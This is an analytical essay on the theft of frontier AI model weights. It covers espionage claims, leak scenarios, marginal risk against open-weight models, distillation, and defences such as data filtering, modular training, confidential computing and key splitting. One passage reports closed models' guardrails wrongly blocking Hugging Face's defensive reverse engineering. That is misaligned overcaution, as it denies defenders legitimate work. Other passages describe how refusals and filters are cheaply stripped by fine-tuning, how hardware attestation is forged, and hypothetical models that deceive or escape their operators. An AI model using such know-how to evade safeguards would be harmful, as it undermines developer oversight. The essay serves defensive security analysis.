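Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence. Coxon may have seen something relevant at work, or he may have inferred it from what he regards as minimal vetting of staff. Even if he is right, a spy employed at either company doesn't necessarily have access to the weights.

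Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told Mint that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". This is a guess from someone whose business depends on the threat, and nobody has established that the OpenAI engineer was a spy.

### Why a short list of known thefts proves little

Reuters has reported few known thefts of weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes no confirmed theft, which is consistent with RAND's count because someone with permission to hold the files can leak them without stealing them.

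These counts say a good deal about public leaks, since a leak of a famous model is hard to miss. They say much less about secret theft. Suppose that states had secretly copied frontier weights five times, and that each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming known. The probability that the public would know of none is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

If five events each had a 90% chance of becoming known, as a public leak might, the probability that all five stayed unknown would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. These figures are invented, but they show why the absence of known cases is strong evidence against a wave of leaks and only weak evidence against a few secret thefts.

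The chance that a state operation becomes known may be low. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. For example, the Washington Post revealed from documents in 2013 that US spy agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

It is still possible that no secret thefts have happened, especially of earlier models, which may not have been worth a state's best efforts.

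### Two scenarios of theft by China

The widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* describes what a state might do with stolen weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in it that AI companies were guarding national secrets with the security of ordinary technology firms. He thought research secrets were the more urgent concern at the time, and that weights would become critical later, when a model could do the work of AI researchers.

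A state that stole such a model could run many copies of it to build better models. Aschenbrenner feared that the victim's lead would then vanish, leaving the two countries in a race with no time to deal with safety problems. He assumed that automated researchers would speed up progress enormously, that the thief would have enough chips to run large numbers of them, and that security would not improve in time.

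In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is an unreleased model that the fictional American company OpenBrain uses for its own research. A monitoring system detects the unusual data transfer, and the company informs the White House. The US government sends security personnel to OpenBrain and authorises cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, while China uses the copy to speed up its research.

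The story assumes that the thief gets a complete, usable set of weights in one operation and already has the data centres and engineers to use them. It also assumes that, although the theft is kept secret from the public, OpenBrain learns almost at once that its control over Agent-2 has ended. This second assumption favours the developer, since espionage typically takes much longer to discover.

Both works are scenarios, not evidence that such a theft has happened or will happen. Some of their assumptions have become easier to believe. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and they designed their standard largely with such models in mind. The assumption about chips is more doubtful. If new abilities come mainly from longer computation, as Ord argued they might, a country with few chips would get much less research out of the same stolen file.

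*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee says he wrote in little more than an hour, supports part of the case. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be well worth stealing if it sped up AI research, for instance by a factor of five. But he doubts that the weights alone would teach a thief much about building the next model, because they reveal little beyond the architecture. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights would probably have stolen many of the research secrets too. In that case the thief could do more than run the stolen model, and Aschenbrenner's two concerns would no longer be separate.

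### A secret copy and a public one

| | Secret copy held by a state | Public leak |
|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | One government at first | Anyone who saves the files, with no reliable count |
| Hardware | National data centres, if the state has enough chips to spare | Anything from a laptop to a data centre |
| Chance of discovery | Low, and perhaps only after months or years | Near certain, usually within days |
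| Ability to retrain | Expert staff and plenty of time, with results kept secret | Varied, but one skilled group can publish its version for everyone |
| Negotiation and deterrence | Possible if the victim knows about the theft and can identify the thief | Very little, because most holders are unknown |

The number of holders matters because a single one can cause a disaster. Suppose that 1,000 people download a leaked model and that each has a one in a thousand chance of using it for a serious attack. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A state is a single holder, and its officials can forbid reckless use. But if it stole the model to attack other countries' computers, the chance of serious misuse might be even higher than 63%, and the state would have far better hardware than most of the 1,000 people.

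A state also has reasons to keep the copy to itself. Banerjee argues that publishing a stolen model would harm the state diplomatically. He also argues that a thief would struggle to make money by offering the model to the public, because the original developer could offer the same service more cheaply. A state might sell the weights to an ally, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee suspects the weights would lose much of their value if good open-weight models were only a few months behind.

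A state that steals a model may not be able to keep it secret, because states get robbed too, as the NSA did when it lost hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers. If a stolen model were lost the same way, the developer might learn of the first theft only when the second thief posted the weights publicly. It would then have missed the chance to prepare during the months when only one government had them.

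#### Recognising the copy

A developer has a fair chance of recognising its own model if it can send the model questions. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase. The developer could then enter the phrase into a suspicious service and see whether it gives that response. The same test would work on files posted online, unless further training had removed the response.

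It would not work on a model that an intelligence agency runs on its own computers and never connects to the internet. The developer would have to rely on traces of the break-in, on a defector, or on its own government's spies. A foreign model with suspiciously similar abilities would be weak evidence, because its makers might have used distillation or made the same discoveries independently.

#### Retraining by a state

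Both stolen and leaked copies can lose their refusals quickly. After a public leak, researchers and the developer can download the altered versions, test them and warn people about the worst. But a state that trains a stolen model for surveillance or weapons research, two of the uses Banerjee lists, has no reason to let outsiders examine the result.

A state might also be better than a hobbyist at correcting faults that would harm its own officials, because it could assign hundreds of engineers to them. The model might therefore be less dangerous to its operator in a state's hands than in a hobbyist's, but more dangerous to everyone else.

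#### Negotiation and deterrence

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. The participants gave the highest importance score to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The paper discloses that several co-authors work for companies that sell AI security services. This matters less here than for their other recommendations, because a government's threat of retaliation is not something those companies sell.

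Deterrence works best before a theft. A state that expects to lose trade, or to suffer a cyberattack in return, may decide that a model isn't worth stealing. But the strength of the threat depends on the chance of being caught, which may be small for the best state operations. Strangers who download a leaked model are even harder to deter, because there are too many of them and most are anonymous.

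After a theft, a government that knows who has the copy can still try to influence what happens to it. It can demand that the thief not publish the model, sell it, or use it against hospitals and power stations, and it can watch for signs that the thief has done any of these. Demanding that the thief delete the weights would achieve little, since the thief could not prove that it had complied.

The two governments might cooperate on safety warnings without either acknowledging the theft. If the developer found that its model could deceive its operators or escape their control, the thief would want to know, and the developer's government might want to tell it. Officials could pass on the warning as general advice about models of that kind. This would be the closest thing to a recall that remains after a state theft, but it would work only if the thief chose to act. The details needed to fix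 a fault may also help the thief make the model more useful.

### When the developer does not know

Suppose a state secretly copies a model in March, and the developer discovers a dangerous fault in June. The developer returns to an older checkpoint, and its logs and every other measurement it can make show that the fault is gone. The state's copy still has the fault, and the developer's public account of it may have helped the state find it.

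After a public leak, the developer would have known in June that its correction was incomplete. It could have warned the people most at risk from the fault, as the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that its tools were missing. After a secret theft, the developer's remaining options would work just as well, but it would have no reason to use them because it wouldn't know about the theft.

An undetected theft can also distort decisions that seem unrelated to it. If a state had copied Mythos Preview on the first day of its restricted release, defenders would have had no head start against that state, but they might have scheduled their repairs as though they had months. A developer might also release a model partly because it trusts its filters and monitoring, without knowing that a version with neither is already in use elsewhere.

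Unlike a public leak, a secret theft would not reliably become known to everyone at the same time. Sometimes the developer and its government would know about it while everyone else did not, as in *AI 2027*. They might stay silent because an announcement could reveal how they had detected the thief, embarrass the company or alarm its investors. Customers and software makers would then go on relying on protection that the developer knew had failed.

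Developers could shorten this period of ignorance by making covert copying slower. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's output intended to increase the time a thief needs from minutes or hours to days or years. A thief who needs a year must stay hidden throughout, and a developer that notices halfway through may still be able to stop the copying while the thief has only part of the weights.

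## Does the loss matter if comparable models are openly available?

Several developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that would have been among the best in the world a few months earlier. The theft of a model's weights still ends the developer's control over one copy, but it may add little danger if the thief could have downloaded a comparable model for free.

### Marginal risk

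Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. For a stolen model, the comparison is with open-weight models, search engines, ordinary hacking tools and anything else the thief could have used instead. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess it. They were writing about models that developers publish on purpose, but their six steps suit a theft equally well:

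1. Name the threat, the people who would carry it out and the resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes the harm worse, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the danger, though the studies were not necessarily wrong. For example, some warned that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

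The answer varied greatly with the type of harm. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models could be tuned to depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop and had already caused documented harm.

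The reassuring verdict on security flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. Theft can reverse this. When a developer restricts a model to a few dozen trusted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a thief with the weights has a better tool than nearly all the world's defenders. The evidence of misuse has also grown. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg the following month.

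The comparison favours open models for many routine tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested open and closed models on hacking exercises for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A thief would not pay Anthropic's list price, but would have to find the hardware to run Opus and would gain nothing on these tasks by stealing it.

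Small marginal risks can also add up. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025 and found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open-weight models did about as well. A developer can then argue that one more release changes little, and the next developer can compare its model with that release. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% together raise it by 63%. Zhang warns that marginal-risk results can mislead unless everyone agrees on the starting point for the comparison.

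### One dangerous ability can disappear in an average

Two models with the same overall score may differ widely in the ability a thief wants. For example, Moonshot AI claimed that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). But UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that the gap was wide on a test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser, although Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model.

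Kimi K3, which was publicly available in July, was roughly comparable to frontier models at writing ordinary software but not at breaking into browsers. A company that lost a frontier model that month therefore couldn't have dismissed the loss by pointing to K3 if the thief wanted to attack browsers.

An average can also mislead in the other direction. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and a House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. In it, an unnamed American AI developer claims that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The developer presumably competes with Zhipu, and the committees were arguing for tighter controls on Chinese models, so the claim needs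 independent confirmation. If the claim is right, a thief who took Mythos Preview this autumn only to write exploits could have downloaded a substitute instead.

Some independent evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists the research institute's findings, describes an October test in which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For each of six releases, it turned the fixes into a working attack at a cost of roughly $1,000. An attacker doesn't need a stolen model to do that. But Mythos Preview was so alarming because it could find unknown flaws, which is harder than writing an exploit for a flaw that somebody else has already found and fixed.

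Marginal risk is also a poor guide to faults specific to one model. Suppose a stolen model tends to deceive its operators. An open-weight model with equal abilities doesn't necessarily share this tendency, so its existence doesn't make the stolen copy safer for the people who use it or are affected by it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known types of misuse and can't account for "unknown unknowns". A developer needs to be able to correct its model largely because of faults that nobody has thought of yet.

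### How many months of control does a theft remove?

Open-weight models follow closed ones after a delay, so a developer's exclusive control over a given level of ability is temporary even if nobody steals anything. Let *L* be the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of a comparable open-weight one, and let *t* be the number of months between the closed model's release and the theft. The theft then removes at most

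max(0, *L* − *t*)

months of exclusive control. If a comparable open-weight model will appear four months after release, a theft on the day of release removes at most about four months. A theft three months later removes about one, and a theft after five months removes none.

Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026, counting from January, and equated the gap in ability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber abilities UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. This table uses four months for general ability and seven, the top of UK AISI's range, for cyber:

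| When the theft happens | Control lost, general ability | Control lost, cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before release | 6 months | 9 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 4 months |
| 5 months after release | None | 2 months |

The top row matters because companies use their best models internally before they sell them. A thief who copies a model at that stage has it before any customer does, and the published lags don't include that period.

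The calculation assumes that the two models have equal abilities. As Kimi K3 shows, that assumption can be badly wrong. The calculation also assumes equal safeguards, which is nearly true for trained refusals because people can soon remove them from either model. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the term for models whose refusals have been removed. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars. But if the open model's developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the model may lack an ability that the stolen one has, and adding it takes more work than removing a refusal.

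The lag must also be predictable. Suppose it is equally likely to be two months or six, so the average is still four. A theft at three months then causes a loss of either zero or three months, which averages 1.5 months instead of one. The loss from a late theft can't fall below zero, but it can be much larger than expected. UK AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

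The harm from a month of lost control also varies. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. WannaCry struck 28 days after the EternalBlue leak, so even one month can matter a lot. If a model's weights were stolen on release day and the developer took 122 days to discover the theft, the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, the whole four months would pass before it could warn anyone.

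The loss in the formula reaches zero when other people have uncontrolled models as good as the stolen one. The theft then matters less because the general situation has become worse, and the developer still cannot correct the stolen copy.

### Distillation as another route

A company can also approach a frontier model's abilities through distillation, which is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics commonly distil models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil competitors' models on a huge scale and through false accounts.

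On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in their advisory, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies regard distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

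Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba gives the most detail on a single campaign. In a June letter to US senators, the company alleged that Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The operators used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Spread evenly over 45 days, the exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer might exceed. A cap on each account's requests would therefore have done little to stop the campaign. These claims come from a competitor of Alibaba, though Anthropic is also the only party with the logs.

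TweakTown points out that the alleged campaign did not give Alibaba Claude's weights, source code or training data. Distillation produces a different model. The student learns from the teacher's answers to the questions the student's developers asked, and combines them with its own architecture and earlier training. It may do well on the subjects they asked about and poorly on others. This could help explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits, a connection The Decoder also makes in its headline. American companies filter requests for exploits, so their hosted models provide few such answers to copy.

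Distillation may not carry over a model's safeguards either. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that a distilled model can have much of the original's ability with weaker limits on its use. The distilled model may also not inherit a hidden fault, because the fault may never show in the answers it learns from. Someone who steals the weights, by contrast, gets all of the original's abilities and faults.

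The teacher's developer can still interfere while the copying is under way. Anthropic says it caught an earlier MiniMax campaign of over 13 million exchanges before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic has also introduced software to recognise the traffic patterns of distillation, tightened identity checks, and begun work on making its answers less useful for training. It can also refuse to offer a model publicly, which leaves a distiller with nothing to query.

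These defences slow the copying but don't end it. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated requests. The article recommends trade restrictions and then sanctions, but concedes that companies have got around such measures by renting computers abroad and setting up new subsidiaries. According to Osmonbekov (2026), current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for other reasons, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

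Better defences against distillation would make stolen weights more valuable. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, and cites an estimate that computing power alone would leave them about 13 months behind. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. These figures are rough, but if they are right, stopping all distillation might double the time before the public could download a model comparable to a stolen one. A company that blocks fake accounts to prevent distillation therefore has more reason to protect its weights.

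### What open access is good for

Open-weight models also reduce some of the harm a theft can do, because defenders can use them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but CBS News reports that their guardrails misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead. One of them was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

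In that emergency, a model that no outside company could filter was more useful to Hugging Face than several stronger ones it did not control. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model when it came out. This is a single case, and closed developers could address the same problem by approving defenders for fewer restrictions. But they would have to do so before an attack, and a small hospital or charity may not have been approved by any of them.

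Hugging Face's Clem Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Both points have some merit, since GLM-5.2 helped a company whose expert staff could set it up within days, but few of the organisations that attackers target have such staff.

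Open weights also have benefits outside security. UK AISI notes that people can run an open-weight model without sending private data to its maker, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because no provider can change or withdraw it. Safety researchers worry about this same permanence. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers need fixed models to repeat one another's experiments, and that publishing weights lets more people, not just one company, decide what behaviour is acceptable.

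More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that such models carry distinct risks but argued that openness helps people find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seemed "at least as likely" to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

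A theft provides hardly any of these benefits, because a secret theft gives the weights only to the thief, whereas deliberate publication gives them to attackers and defenders on the same day. The benefits of open-weight models therefore don't show that a stolen model is harmless.

### Chinese developers hold back

The lag estimates cover a period when Chinese companies published nearly everything they made. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that this was changing. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI had still published GLM-5.3 in August, but only after security reviews and after warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

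The Chinese government is moving in the same direction. In October its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. The proposal is only a draft, and China has strong commercial reasons to keep its models popular overseas.

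If these restrictions last, the open-weight substitute for a stolen model may arrive late or never. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a comparable model appears after four months, as before, and a 10% chance that it takes 24 months. The expected loss from a theft on release day rises from four months to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 months. For a theft three months after release, it rises from one month to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 months. The probabilities are invented, but even a small chance of a long delay greatly increases the expected loss, especially for late thefts that would otherwise seem unimportant.

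The effect would be greatest for the abilities that make theft dangerous. Tencent and Moonshot cut back offensive cyber functions and left the rest of their models strong, so the average lag could stay near four months while the lag in hacking ability grew. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training makes misuse harder but can't eliminate the risk. A skilled group might train some of the missing ability back in, and everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 or its predecessors can still use them.

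Withholding weights also gives the Chinese companies something to lose. When Alibaba published its best models, nobody had a reason to steal them. Now that it keeps the flagship Qwen on its own servers, it can filter, update and withdraw that model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs, as long as nobody else obtains a copy.

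## Can correction be arranged so that one theft does not remove all of it?

A company that keeps its weights private can prepare for losing them, but its preparations must still work when someone else holds the weights. A few might, because they limit the information the model contains, restrict which hardware can open the weights file, or protect the people and systems that a copy could harm.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

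If a developer removes texts about dangerous viruses from the training data, the finished model and every copy of it will contain less information about those viruses. The developer doesn't have to find stolen copies or persuade anyone to cooperate.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) was the most thorough early test of this idea. (Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI is not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.) The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered. To filter the data, a program first checked each document against a list of terms common in papers on hazardous biology. It approved those with fewer than two of the terms, which were more than 90% of the total. A small language model then read the rest and judged which were about hazardous biology. Filtering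 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The strictest version skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document that matched the word list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final one. These must have included a lot of harmless biology, but the filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons, chosen to be harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on this set by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a second test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test.

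The researchers then attacked their own models as a thief would, by fine-tuning them on papers about the subject they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of the post-training methods but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

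#### What the filtered models could do with supplied documents

A filtered model can still use information it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A thief could therefore get around much of the filter by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

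A second technique, circuit breaking, helped with this by training a model to scramble its internal processing of a forbidden subject. Models trained this way did badly even when the text they were given contained the answer. But all of the defences failed when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds less then. That argument is fair for a single fact, but weaker for a project in which the model has to combine hundreds of papers.

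Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency can arise from almost any text. Filtering might therefore keep virology out of a stolen model, but it offers little protection against a tendency to deceive that nobody discovered until after the theft.

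#### What it costs to undo the filter

Running ten thousand steps costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues used the hours O'Brien's team reported to calculate that one full attack takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200, or $50. They put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100 if the attacker already has suitable training texts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

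The texts may be the harder part. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect something similar. This would stop many amateurs who had downloaded a leaked model, but it would do little to stop a state with its own biologists or a well-funded group, which could then share its version.

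Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering in a field where the data is freely available. They trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data, and then tried to restore the missing ability. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time and cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard where the missing data is public.

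### Stronger filters in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge after token filtering as after a standard method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

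The factor of 7,000 compares the filtered model with weaker models trained from scratch. It does not measure how much work it would take to repair the filtered model. A thief does not need to repeat the original training, because the stolen model can already read and reason and needs further training on only one subject.

The largest gain in resistance to such repairs comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents and then used some of them as a negative lesson. After every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring the model level with an unfiltered one of the same size:

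| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows with size, which is encouraging, since frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the biggest model here. But 2.09 million tokens is only the length of 15 or 20 books, and about 0.01% of the model's training data. On medical exam questions, the advantage over Rathi and Radford's kind of filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. These figures can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different subjects, model sizes and endpoints. Nobody has yet published a comparable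 attack on a filtered frontier model, and few developers report such attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* could find only one frontier open-weight model with a published fine-tuning attack before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Storing the dangerous part separately

Filtering takes knowledge away from honest users as well as thieves. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need the information that was removed. Anthropic, which has experimented with removing weapons information from training data, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities.

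In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a training method that steers what a model learns about dangerous subjects into separate modules, which are extra blocks of weights that the developer can attach or leave off. A post about the work, *Modular pretraining enables access control*, describes an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. By attaching different modules, the researchers could make it match any of five models trained separately on different data. They tested the approach on models of up to 5 billion parameters.

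Roland and colleagues proposed the design for access control, but it could also limit what a thief gets. A company might keep the general model on thousands of servers and the virology module on a few machines in one locked room, for a short list of approved laboratories. Someone who broke into the ordinary servers would then get a model with little knowledge of virology. If the company stores the modules on the same servers as the general model, a thief can take everything at once.

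A very capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. One reply to this objection, in an online discussion of the method by Roland and colleagues, is that the model would at least have to use computing power to do so, for example by reading millions of tokens of virology. This would slow a group with two rented servers much more than it would slow a state.

### Weights that only approved hardware can open

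Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. The difficulty is that a model can't run while its weights are encrypted, so the plain numbers have to exist somewhere. Confidential computing tries to confine them to the inside of a processor that even the owner of the machine can't look into. A system for model weights could work like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and publishes the means to check its signatures.
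2. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
3. When a machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. This is called attestation.
4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor on the approved list, and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has inspected.
5. If both checks succeed, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this processor can read.
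6. The processor decrypts the weights in protected memory. The approved software answers requests and has no command for copying the weights out.
7. After a set time the machine must ask for the key again, and the developer can refuse.

The last step would give the developer something close to a recall. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot decrypt it without a key, and a thief who steals the whole server can use it only until the next renewal. As long as the thief cannot break the hardware's protections, one theft does not remove every means of correction.

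Parts of such a system are in commercial use. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre processors support confidential computing. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, lets an iPhone check a server's software before sending it any data, though it is meant to protect the user's privacy rather than Apple's weights. Securing every copy of a frontier model in this way is a much larger task, and today's commercial AI chips do not meet the draft SL5 standard.

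The hardware can also fail. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret signing keys from protected systems by Intel and AMD. An attacker with such a key can forge the attestation and make an unprotected machine look like an approved one. The researchers showed that this also undermined the checks on Nvidia's processors. The attack needs physical access to a machine, which an outside hacker lacks but a dishonest technician or a government with a data centre on its territory may have.

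After a breach like this, the thief has the unencrypted weights and can copy them like any other file, because the protection was in the hardware and not in the model itself. The developer can remove the compromised processor from the approved list and encrypt later versions under a new key, but it can't restore protection to the stolen version. Hardware protection therefore makes a usable theft less likely but doesn't help after one has happened.

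### Dividing custody of the weights

Whoever controls the key server could still release everything. A company can guard against a single dishonest or careless person by dividing the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. It is based on the fact that you need two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and that all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

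f(x) = 7 + 3x

The company gives each of three people one point on the line, f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 or f(3) = 5. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the key, f(0) = 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one line through that person's point. The company can require three or more people by using a curve of higher degree. Real keys are far larger than 7, but the method is the same.

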